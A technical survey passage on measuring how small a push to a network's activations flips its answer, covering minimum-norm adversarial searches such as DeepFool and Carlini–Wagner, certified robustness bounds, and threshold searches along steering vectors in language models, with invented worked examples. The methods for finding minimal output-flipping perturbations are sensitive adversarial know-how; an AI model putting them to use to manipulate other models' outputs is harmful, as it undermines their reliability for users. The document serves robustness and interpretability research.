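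A two-coordinate site shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the concept score rises by 1 per unit along either coordinate, so **q** = (1, 1), and the intervention must raise it by 1. Suppose also that **G** is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so moving along the first coordinate disturbs the output nine times as much as moving the same distance along the second.

- The shortest push is (0.5, 0.5). Its length is 0.71 and its divergence is ½(0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.125 nats.
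- The least disturbing push is (0.1, 0.9). Its length is 0.91 and its divergence is ½(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81) = 0.045 nats.

The second push is 28% longer but disturbs the output 64% less. If **q** lay along a single coordinate axis, the two pushes would be the same.

Real models are much more uneven than this example. Wang and colleagues computed **G** exactly for GPT-2 Small and found its weight concentrated in the equivalent of 18 to 131 of 768 directions, depending on the layer. An approximate calculation for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B gave only about 3 to 6 of 4,096 directions.

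The experiments compared FishBack with five existing steering methods on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They measured off-target divergence after each method had changed the concept's probability by the same amount. The existing methods had median divergences 1.4 to 6.5 times as high as FishBack's on GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as high at the early and middle layers of the larger models. Some of that advantage comes from parts of the procedure other than the metric, **G**. Replacing **G** with the identity matrix, to isolate its effect, raised the divergence by factors of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama and 2.45 on Qwen. The metric gave no significant gain around three quarters of the way through the larger models.

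The tested procedure also differs from the closed formula. Because **G** is nearly singular, the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it. They also fix how much of each step goes along **q**, and take up to 30 steps. The quadratic estimate of the divergence is accurate only for small pushes, although in a synthetic model the direction stayed close to optimal for much larger ones. An experimenter can therefore use **G** to choose a direction, but should measure the divergence by running the pushed model.

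### Which units to report together

For each flip, the most useful pair of numbers is the Euclidean length of the push and the length of the activation at the same token, from which readers can calculate the relative length. Expressing the push's length as a number of natural changes shows whether it is large compared with ordinary variation, provided that the study names the prompts used to measure those changes. Measuring off-target divergence also shows the push's side effects on the next token. A coefficient helps others reproduce the experiment only if the study also reports the length of the stored vector.

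When a push is longer than about a tenth of the activation's length, the angle between the original and new activations and the new activation's length are worth reporting separately. A push at right angles to the activation lengthens it by only 0.5% if the push is a tenth of the activation's length, but by 12% if it is half. Mahalanobis distance is also worth reporting when the study samples many more activations than the number of dimensions it measures them in.

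The study should also name the unit its search minimised. For one prompt and site, Euclidean length, relative length and natural changes differ only by constant factors, so the same push is smallest in all three. A different push may be smallest when measured by angle, Mahalanobis distance or output disturbance. Converting the shortest push into one of these other units gives that push's size, but the margin in that unit may be smaller, so finding it requires a separate search.

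## Searching every direction for the shortest push

The linear formula *g*/|**w**| gives the exact margin only when the answer gap changes linearly with the push. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so a search has to keep recomputing it. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed for image classifiers, recomputes the gradient and reapplies the formula at each step. Later methods usually find shorter pushes, sometimes much shorter. The comparisons below use Euclidean length unless another unit is given.

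### DeepFool and a worked example

DeepFool starts from the unmodified input and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the answer gap and its gradient at the current point.
2. Move against the gradient by *g*/|**w**|, which is the distance to the boundary if the gap is linear.
3. Stop if the answer has flipped, and otherwise go back to step 1.

The push is the sum of these moves. The moves can approach the boundary without ever crossing it, so the original method multiplies the final push by 1.02. This helps when the goal is only a flip, but it further lengthens a push that has already overshot. To measure a margin, an experimenter can shorten the push by bisection, keeping its direction and repeatedly testing the midpoint between a length that flips the answer and one that doesn't. Ten rounds narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000.

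In an invented example, the site has two coordinates and the answer gap is *f*(*a*, *b*) = 4 − *a*² − *b*. The activation starts at (1, 1), where the gap is 2. The gradient is (−2*a*, −1), or (−2, −1) at the start, with a length of √5 ≈ 2.236. The first move has length 2/2.236 ≈ 0.894 and ends at (1.8, 1.4). The gap there is 4 − 3.24 − 1.4 = −0.64, so the answer has flipped and DeepFool stops. The first move overshot because the gap falls faster as *a* grows.

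Bisecting back along the same line shortens the push to 0.713, ending at about (1.64, 1.32). No shorter push in that direction works, but the nearest point on the boundary, at about (1.67, 1.20), lies in a slightly different direction and is 0.702 away. The first move was 27% longer than this minimum, and bisection cut the excess to 1.5%.

With many possible answers, DeepFool calculates *g*/|**w**| for each rival at every step and moves to the nearest linearised boundary. The nearest rival can change from one step to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that this greedy procedure may miss the shortest push. It still found much smaller pushes than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the same size for every picture. For the GoogLeNet classifier, DeepFool's average push was 0.19% of the picture's length, compared with 4.7% for the single step, so the single-step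 method would have made the network look about 25 times as robust.

### Checking and correcting the push

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) checks whether the push found by a search has two properties of the shortest push. First, no shorter multiple of the shortest push flips the answer, because it ends exactly at the boundary. Second, it meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise a nearby point on the boundary would be closer to the start. The second check measures the cosine between the push and the direction in which the gap falls fastest at the push's endpoint, which should be 1.

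DeepFool failed both checks on ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Most of its pushes still caused a flip when the researchers shortened them by nearly a tenth. The average cosine was only 0.14, an angle of about 82°, compared with 0.21 on a larger network and 0.89 on LeNet, a much simpler one.

The correction keeps only the part of the push that is perpendicular to the boundary. If **n** is the unit vector along which the gap falls fastest at the end of the push **d**, the new push is

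**(d·n) n.**

In the worked example, the bisected push is (0.637, 0.319) and **n** is (0.956, 0.292), so the cosine between them is already 0.986. The correction gives (0.672, 0.205), which has length 0.703 and ends just past the boundary. Another bisection shortens it to 0.702, the true minimum to three decimal places.

SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the answer flips, then applies the correction once. If the correction undoes the flip, it starts again from the corrected point. This raised the cosine from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on the larger network. The higher cosines still correspond to angles of about 44° and 37°, so many of the pushes were probably not the shortest.

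A push can also pass both checks without being the shortest. In the worked example, the boundary curves round to the other side of the starting point. The push to (−1.47, 1.84) meets the boundary at a right angle, and no shorter multiple of it causes a flip, but its length is 2.61, nearly four times the minimum. A search that begins to the left of *a* = 0 moves towards that point.

### Minimum-norm optimisers and fixed budgets

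Other methods use general-purpose optimisation. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the push plus a weighted penalty for not flipping the answer. If the weight is too small, the answer doesn't flip, and if it is too large, the push is longer than necessary. The method therefore repeats the optimisation with different weights, which is slow.

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) sets the direction and length of the push separately, so it doesn't need the weight that balances length against success. The gradient determines how the direction changes, while the length shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. Fast minimum-norm (FMN) extends the idea to other measures of the push's size, such as the number of coordinates changed.

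Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these methods on an ordinary classifier of small colour photographs and on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist such pushes.

| Search | Photographs: median length | Photographs: gradient computations | Digits: share flipped | Digits: median length | Digits: gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 |
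| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 4.6% | none given | 90,000 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 99.3% | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 89.1% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |

All the methods except DeepFool found pushes of similar length on the ordinary network. The choice of method mattered much more on the robust network, where Carlini–Wagner failed on almost every picture despite using the most computation.

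In a fixed-budget attack, the experimenter sets a maximum length, and the attack tries to flip the answer without exceeding it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used such attacks to search for the margin. They doubled the limit after each failure and halved it after each success until they had one of each, then bisected between the two. Each test searches over many directions, whereas bisection along a line tests only one. If the attack misses a push that exists, the bisection moves to larger limits and the final estimate is too long.

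AttackBench compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. Its optimality score compares an attack's pushes with the shortest that any tested attack found for each picture, and an attack that always matches the shortest scores 100%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, DDN scored 92.9%, and so did APGD, a fixed-budget attack wrapped in the bisection. A good fixed-budget attack can therefore do as well as a method designed to find the shortest push. FMN scored 90.8%, while two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%. Five of the benchmark's eight authors had helped design DDN or FMN, and the benchmark didn't include SuperDeepFool.

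An attack's score also depends on which software implementation is used. On the larger ImageNet pictures, one implementation of APGD scored 95.9% and another 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues found that the two minimised different loss functions by default. In a separate test, which measured size as the sum of absolute changes, a third implementation scored 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original. The third implementation used five random starts instead of one, which used up the computing budget before it could try smaller pushes.

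No single attack was best for every picture, so in *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several and kept the shortest push that any of them found. They chose the combination using 17 classifiers and tested it on 13 others. Given 12,000 passes per picture, nearly three quarters of which went to random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong answers, it scored between 98.4% and 99.95% for Euclidean length. These scores compare each search only with other searches, so even 100% would not show that a push is the shortest possible.

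### An early experiment on text

In *Geometry matters*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied a similar search to small text classifiers. They took 500 Yelp reviews that a network had to label positive or negative. For each review, they computed the Fisher matrix of the output with respect to the text's embedding, the vectors that represent its words. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small push in the most sensitive direction, and the matching eigenvector gives that direction. The researchers then used bisection to find how far along the eigenvector they had to push the embedding to flip the label.

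Reviews with larger eigenvalues tended to flip at shorter distances. The correlation between eigenvalue and flip distance was −0.41 for a convolutional network, −0.36 for FastText and −0.40 for an LSTM, an older type of language network. The eigenvalue accounted for only about 13% to 17% of the variation in distance.

The link is weak partly because the eigenvalue and the linear margin combine confidence and gradient length differently. When there are only two labels, the top eigenvector lies along **w**, the gradient of the answer gap *g*, so the experiment resembles a single DeepFool step followed by bisection. The eigenvalue is *p*(1 − *p*)|**w**|², where *p* is the probability of the current label, while the linear margin is *g*/|**w**|. For instance, the two earlier prompts with a margin of 20 have gaps of 2.0 and 1.0, and the first has an eigenvalue about twice as large.

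### What changes inside a language model

The same methods work on activations, because a backward pass can compute the gradient at any site. Unlike pixels, activations don't have to stay within a fixed range. Hidden layers can also have far more coordinates than a picture has pixels, so *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses a modified DeepFool at the hidden layers of image classifiers instead of an optimiser that needs more computation. It takes only a fraction of each DeepFool move before recomputing the gradient. In the worked example, half a move leads to (1.4, 1.2), where the gap is still 0.84 and the new gradient points more directly towards the closest part of the boundary.

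The search may push one token position in the prompt or all of them. If each position gets its own push, a natural measure of total size is the square root of the summed squared lengths. In the linear case, the margin is *g* divided by the square root of the summed squared gradient lengths. With a gap of 2.0 and a gradient of length 0.5 at each of ten positions, the margin is 1.26, compared with 4 for pushing any one position alone.

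The number of rivals is a larger problem. Vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens, and before the last layer DeepFool needs a separate backward pass for each rival it considers. A practical search can consider only a handful of leading tokens, as Scionis and colleagues did with the nine most likely wrong labels. The flip check still covers the whole vocabulary, so leaving out a rival can make the measured margin too long but never too short. At the last layer the gradients come almost directly from the unembedding, so checking every token is feasible. A forced choice avoids the problem because it has only one rival.

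Shimao and Khern-am-nuai give some evidence about how many alternative tokens matter. In a test on words and numbers rather than punctuation, the first changed token was the original runner-up in 62.8% of flips and one of the top five alternatives in 87.6%. In their main test, the top-five share was 69.5%. These tests did not search for the shortest push that causes a flip, so the shares may differ for a minimum-norm search.

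Text generation adds another difficulty because choosing the top token is not differentiable. The usual solution is to hold the preceding text fixed and take the gradient of the gap at one position, as Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did. They tested only a fixed list of lengths along the initial gradient, so they didn't measure the shortest push at each position. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) likewise pushes the last layer's activation in steps along a gradient, one answer token at a time, and uses the resulting changes to predict whether the answer is correct.

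To change a whole reply, an experimenter can choose an alternative text in advance and follow the gradient of the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities. Equal log-probabilities don't guarantee that greedy decoding will switch, so the experimenter still has to generate the reply at each candidate push. Searching over every possible reply is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ sequences of length 50. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) concludes that computing the exact boundary for complete texts may be impossible in practice.

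Rounding limits how precisely the final bisection can locate the crossing point. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) constructed near-ties between two tokens and mapped which one scored higher after tiny changes to the activation. The higher-scoring token switched back and forth many times across the map. At that scale there is no single crossing point, so bisection should stop once the remaining interval is no larger than the uncertainty from rounding.

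### How to recognise a failed search

Every search gives an upper bound on the shortest push, so a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. Someone who tested the digit classifier only with Carlini–Wagner might have concluded that more than 95% of the pictures could not be flipped, even though SuperDeepFool flipped all of them. Comparisons between models can also be misleading, since the same search may work well on one model and badly on the other.

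If one restart finds a push of 2.61 and another finds 0.702, the first stopped at a local minimum, and a third might find an even shorter push. Agreement between restarts is some evidence that they found the shortest push, but not proof, because they may all have missed the same region. A search also ended too early if more computation keeps improving its results. On the digit classifier, for example, FMN flipped 67.8% of pictures after 100 iterations and 89% after 1,000.

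Vanishing gradients are another sign, and the loss function can cause them. With two possible answers, the gradient of the current answer's log-probability contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is that answer's probability. When *p* is 99.999%, this factor makes the gradient 100,000 times smaller, and rounding may turn it into zero. The gradient of the answer gap doesn't contain this factor, so the gap is usually the better choice, but its gradient can still become very small on an activation plateau. If the gap is 2.0 and its gradient has length 0.001, DeepFool's first move has length 2,000, which is 20 times the length of the activation in the earlier example. Smaller moves or a random starting point may help the search leave the plateau.

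A patch or steering vector at the same site that already flips the answer is a useful test of the search. Its length is an upper bound on the margin, so a competent search should find a push at least as short.

Leaving out prompts that the search failed to flip biases the average towards prompts that are easy to flip. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this with images by adding random noise after each failure and running DeepFool again until it succeeded. If repeated attempts fail, the study should report how many prompts never flipped and the longest push it tried. The margin for those prompts may still be smaller than that push, because a shorter push could work in a direction that wasn't searched. Only a certified lower bound, which covers every direction, can rule that out.

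## Proving that no smaller push would cause the flip

Any push that flips the answer gives an upper bound on the causal margin. A lower bound requires a proof that no push up to some length, in any direction, changes the answer. Researchers call this proof a certificate and the length it covers the certified radius. If the certified radius is 1 and the shortest flipping push found has length 4, the margin lies between 1 and 4, provided both lengths refer to the same prompt, site, unit and set of allowed pushes.

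Searching usually takes much less computation than proving, so it makes sense to search first. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a tool that spends up to ten seconds looking for a flip within a chosen radius, and attempts a proof only if it finds none. The proof can fail even when no flip exists, if the bounds are too loose. Repeating the procedure at different radii gives the largest radius the tool can certify.

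### The exact margin at the output matrix

At one site the two bounds meet. The unembedding multiplies a vector **h** by the output matrix, which has one row per token, so a token's logit is the dot product of its row with **h**. If **r**ₐ is the row of the current answer and **r**ⱼ the row of a rival, the gap between them is (**r**ₐ − **r**ⱼ)·**h**. This is linear for pushes of any length, so the formula *g*/|**w**| is exact, with the difference between the rows as the gradient:

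**M = the minimum over all rivals *j* of (rₐ − rⱼ)·h / |rₐ − rⱼ|.**

In an invented model with two coordinates and three tokens, **h** is (4, 2). The answer's row is (2, 1), the runner-up's is (1.5, 1) and the third token's is (2, −0.5), so the logits are 10, 8 and 7. The runner-up has a gap of 2 and a row difference of length 0.5, so it is 2/0.5 = 4 away. The third token has a larger gap of 3, but its row difference has length 1.5, so it is only 3/1.5 = 2 away, and the margin is 2. A push of (0, −2) confirms this by changing the logits to 8, 6 and 8, an exact tie between the answer and the third token.

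One step earlier, the last layer's output **x** still has to pass through the final normalisation, which divides it by its root mean square. A push to **x** also changes that divisor, so the gap is no longer linear and *g*/|**w**| is no longer exact. Models such as Llama then only multiply each coordinate by a fixed gain. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of the gap, so in these models the boundary with each rival is still flat. The exact distance to it is **v**·**x**/|**v**|, where **v** is the row difference with each coordinate multiplied by its gain. The gradient formula overestimates this distance, by 15% if **x** and **v** are 60° apart. GPT-2's normalisation also adds a bias, which bends the flat boundary into a cone, so the distance needs a different calculation.

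### The token constraint bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose another measure at the same site. Their token constraint bound estimates how far **h** can move before the list of next-token probabilities changes by more than a tolerance ε, measured as a Euclidean distance. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and row **r**ᵢ, and **μ** is the average row weighted by probability, the bound is

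**δ = ε / √(sum over all tokens of *p*ᵢ² |rᵢ − μ|²).**

The denominator combines how sensitive each probability is to each coordinate of **h**. It is large when several probable tokens have rows that are far apart.

This bound differs from the distance to a flip because its formula uses only the sensitivities at the starting point. As the model becomes certain of its answer, those sensitivities approach zero and the bound grows without limit, even though the boundary stays at a finite distance. The table compares the two measures for an invented case with only two tokens, whose rows are 1 apart. It uses ε = 1, as Liu and colleagues did in all their experiments.

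| Answer gap | Probabilities | Distance to a flip | Token constraint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 88% and 12% | 2 | 6.7 |
| 11.29 | 99.999% and 0.001% | 11.29 | about 56,600 |

A tolerance of 1 is also larger than the change needed for a flip. Moving from 88% and 12% to a tie changes the list of probabilities by only 0.54.

The experiments with Llama-3.1-8B show the same mismatch. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of −0.40 with the answer gap, so it tended to be higher where the runner-up was closer. The bound mostly followed how evenly the model spread its probability over many tokens. It rose with the gap only on 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62. On one version of a school maths problem, which the model got wrong, the bound was 49,450 and the gap was 11.29. If the top two tokens held all the probability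 there, a push of about 10 would flip the answer.

The bound may still help in choosing prompts. When Liu and colleagues selected prompts for both accuracy and a high bound, worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt was 65%. It was 40% when they selected prompts that made the correct answer most probable, although average accuracy was nearly the same (72% and 70%).

### Certificates for deeper sites

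#### Lipschitz constants

If a function has Lipschitz constant *L*, moving its input by a distance *t* moves its output by at most *Lt*. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* how this bound gives a certificate. If *L* applies to the whole list of logits, no push shorter than *g*/(√2 *L*) can flip the answer, where *g* is the gap between the answer's logit and the rival's. The factor √2 allows for the answer's logit falling while the rival's rises.

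The guarantee covers every direction, but it is useful only if *L* is not far too large. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid *L*, but this assumes that each layer stretches the push as much as it can, in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports constants of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7 for the layers of a tiny four-layer transformer. Their product is about 57,000. With a gap of 2, the certified radius would be 0.000025, even if the output layer added no further stretching. The method works better near the output. For example, *WARP* (2026) certifies a radius around an inner activation using the norms of only two weight matrices.

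Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. An attention score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so lengthening one makes the score more sensitive to changes in the other. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), the Lipschitz bound grows with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. An experimenter can instead calculate a constant for a limited region around the activation. They can also replace attention with a version that has a bounded constant, such as those reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), but then the certificate applies to a different model.

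#### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bounds give the lowest and highest value that each coordinate could take after each operation. If the answer's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other answer, no allowed push can flip the answer. But intervals don't capture relations between quantities. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic places *x* − *x* between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Linear bounds, such as those of the CROWN method, keep some of these relations by bounding each quantity from above and below with linear functions of the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) first extended this approach to attention.

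Attention loosens both kinds of bound because a push can change queries and keys together. The bounds allow each to take its worst value separately, even if no single push could produce both. The resulting error passes through the softmax and into every later layer.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard when the query and a key can both vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. If the query is fixed, the exact calculation takes a median of 0.13 seconds per GPT-2 head. The query is fixed, for instance, when the experimenter pushes an earlier token position and measures how the next attention head responds at the last position.

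For a varying query, Ataei developed a certificate whose error shrinks with the square of the allowed push. In tests with a fixed query, where the true worst case was known, the certificate was tighter than linear bounds on every GPT-2 head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Linear bounds can therefore make a head look much more fragile than it is. The certificate covers one head at a time, so it doesn't show how large a push is needed to change the model's answer.

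#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids following the layers altogether. The experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the activation, runs the model many times and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the winning answer appears with probability *p*, which is above one half. Then no push shorter than

**σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)**

can change the majority answer, where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies.

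Attention doesn't loosen this bound, because the method treats the model as a black box. But the guarantee is statistical, and it applies to the majority vote over noisy runs rather than to the original model. The method may also need a lot of noise. If 10,000 noisy runs all give the same answer, *p* is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 3.2σ. Certifying a radius of 4, the worst-case push in the running example, would then require σ = 1.25. Over 4,096 coordinates, that noise has a length of about 80, compared with 100 for the activation itself.

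*CluCERT* (2025) and *CertMoE* (2026) adapt smoothing to large language models. However, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certifying text generated token by token remains difficult.

### Certified mechanistic interpretability

Zhang and colleagues' method keeps more of the relations between activations that interval bounds lose. They allow every coordinate of every token embedding to change by up to ε, and write the possible activations as polynomials in a set of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Queries and keys depend on the same variables, so their product accounts for how they change together. The method also uses the constraint that attention weights sum to one. For later layers, it replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation around the original input and adds an allowance for the error.

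Much of the work concerns whether an internal state can flip, in particular whether the token that an attention head attends to most can change. The researchers also certified final outputs, namely the sentiment label from BERT-tiny (a small text classifier) and the next token from GPT-2. They attacked the same models to find out how many cases could possibly be certified.

| Model and criterion | Radius ε | Certified | Not flipped by the attack |
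|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters), label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 small (124 million), top attended token, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, top attended token, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), top attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 small, next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2 small, next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

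The difference between the last two columns is the share of cases left undecided. This share grows with depth and model size, but linear bounds did much worse, certifying only 0.2% of cases at GPT-2 small's second layer. The calculation for GPT-2 medium took about 2,700 seconds per text.

Only the first-layer result in the table rests entirely on derived bounds. For the others, the researchers estimated part of the error from 20 to 30 sampled pushes and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor. In the GPT-2 next-token test, an attack flipped two cases certified with a factor of 1.5, so they raised the factor to 2. Attacks then contradicted none of the certificates in 450 output tests. A strict bound on the error also exists, but in the four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

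A separate criterion, whether chosen tokens keep enough of a head's attention, has a more serious problem. At a radius of 0.005 in GPT-2 small's first layer, the method certified 85.4% of cases, but only 44.8% survived the attack. If both figures use the same cases and criterion, the method falsely certified at least 40% of the cases.

#### How small the radii are

Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings is from its nearest neighbour, using the largest difference in any coordinate as the distance. The minimum was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. A radius of 0.001 is therefore one thirtieth of the minimum and about 1% of the median, so replacing any token with another, even its nearest neighbour, goes far beyond the certified region. These figures apply only to BERT-tiny, since GPT-2's embeddings may have a different scale.

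The bound also depends on how the size of a push is measured. A certificate that lets each coordinate change by up to 0.001 covers every push with a Euclidean length of up to 0.001. It also covers some much longer pushes, up to 0.078 if the change is spread evenly over all 6,144 coordinates of eight GPT-2 embeddings. But a push slightly longer than 0.001 could lie along a single coordinate and fall outside the certified set, so the certificate proves only that the Euclidean margin is at least 0.001.

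### What to report without a certificate

Certificates that track a push through a pretrained transformer's layers have covered models with up to 355 million parameters for attention in an early layer, and up to 124 million for the next token if we include certificates that rely partly on sampling. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that two standard verification methods, SMT solvers and abstract interpretation, still apply only to small networks. For a middle layer of a model with billions of parameters, practitioners will usually have no useful lower bound on the push needed to cause a flip.

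A study can still compute the exact margin at the output matrix for a model of any size, and that margin is worth reporting alongside results for deeper sites. For those sites, the study should describe the shortest flipping push it found as an upper bound on the margin, state that it has no certified lower bound, and give the search method and computing budget. The linear estimate *g*/|**w**| can't serve as a lower bound, because it may be larger than the true margin.

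Testing random pushes can support a weaker, statistical claim. If none of 3,000 random pushes of a given length flips the answer, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of such pushes would. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses related statistics to guarantee performance on perturbed versions of a prompt, up to a stated failure rate. We can learn little about the worst case from such results. In the running example, thousands of random pushes of length 10 could all leave the answer unchanged, even though the smallest push that flips it has length 4.

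## Finding the threshold along one chosen direction

Many experimenters start with a particular direction, such as a steering vector for refusal, and want to know how far they must push along it before the answer flips. That distance is the causal margin when the allowed set contains only pushes along that line. Finding it can be difficult even though only one number varies, because the answer may flip and then flip back, vary from run to run, or become incoherent before it flips.

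### Scan first, then bisect

A search along a fixed direction has five steps:

1. Scale the direction to length 1 and decide on the longest push to test.
2. Run the model at a coarse grid of lengths in both signs, recording the answer and the answer gap each time.
3. In each sign, find the shortest tested push that flips the answer. A crossing lies between that push and the grid point before it.
4. Bisect between those two lengths.
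5. Check that the text just past the crossing is still coherent.

In the running example, the linear formula gave a threshold of 8 along a direction 60° from the worst case. Suppose the gap curves slightly, so the true threshold is 9.3. Testing lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places it between 8 and 16, and tests at 12, 10 and 9 narrow this to between 9 and 10. Ten rounds of bisection in all reduce the uncertainty to 0.008. The search takes 22 pushed runs, including six at negative lengths, which are tested because a push that moves the answer away from one rival can move it towards another.

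The scan comes first because bisection may find a later crossing instead of the first one. If the answer flips at 3, flips back at 6 and flips again at 12, a bisection that starts with 0 and 16 tests 8, finds the original answer there and converges on 12, four times the true threshold. A scan can still miss a flip if the answer changes and changes back between two grid points. A recorded gap that comes close to zero and then grows again is a reason to test more lengths nearby.

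### Why an answer can flip back

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory of steering strength explains how this can happen. They study a simplified model with no attention or normalisation. Each context has its own freely trained vector, and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from another concept. They assume the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

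For each token *z*, let *M*(*z*) be its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average after contexts that don't. If *p*(*z*) is the token's original probability, then steering with strength α changes it to

***p*(*z*) e^(α*M*(*z*)) / (sum over all tokens *y* of *p*(*y*) e^(α*M*(*y*))).**

The derivative of this expression is the token's current probability times the difference between *M*(*z*) and the probability-weighted average of *M* over all tokens. A token therefore gains probability as long as its *M* is above the average. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high *M*, which raises the average until it exceeds the *M* of nearly every token. Most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, except that tokens with the highest *M* keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling.

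The formula also implies that the gap between any two tokens' logits changes linearly with α. Two tokens can swap places only once, so a token that loses the lead never regains it. An answer can still flip back if two different tokens express it. Suppose a model answers a question with "No", "Yes" or "Never", with logits of 4, 3 and 0 and *M* values of 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength α | "No" | "Yes" | "Never" | Answer |
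|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% | negative |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% | positive |
| 4 | 1% | 27% | 72% | negative |

"Yes" leads only between strengths of 1 and 3. An experimenter who tested 0 and 4 alone would conclude that the answer never flipped.

In a real transformer the gaps don't change linearly, so even a single token might regain the lead. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as a push applied at every token position grows stronger, the final normalisation makes the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector. We can therefore learn little about the prompt from a flip that appears only at very high strengths.

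The tests of the theory covered eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters and twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. Each plot tracks the eight tokens that were most probable at a steering strength of 200. The probabilities of most of these tokens rose to a peak and then fell as the strength increased, while a few kept rising. This supports the predicted shape of the curves, though only for tokens that strong steering makes most probable.

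The theory also predicts that the total probability of all the target concept's tokens rises steadily, so a criterion based on that total would have only one crossing. To test this, the researchers had a language model judge whether generated text contained the concept. The curves mostly rose as predicted. One exception was Gemma 3 1B steered towards "evil", where the score rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had wrongly accepted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the early rise. A threshold search using the original instructions could have stopped at a false crossing during that early rise.

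Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a different pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. The average score for the target behaviour peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. The two studies may disagree because they gave their judges different scoring instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told theirs to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, whereas Bas and Novak wrote a separate scoring guide for each behaviour.

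### Thresholds for random outcomes

When a model samples its text, the threshold has to be the length at which an average outcome passes some level.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks while pushing the models' activations towards an unrelated topic at every generated token. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic. Without a push, the average score was about 90. The threshold for each direction was the push strength at which the average score for the model's first attempt fell to 30.

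Ordinary bisection is unreliable here because a single misleading run can make it discard the half that contains the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues instead used probabilistic bisection, which keeps a probability distribution over the threshold's possible locations. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) describes the algorithm, which tests the median of the distribution and then shifts probability towards the side the result indicates. If each result is correct with probability *p*, the algorithm multiplies the density by 2*p* on that side and by 2(1 − *p*) on the other.

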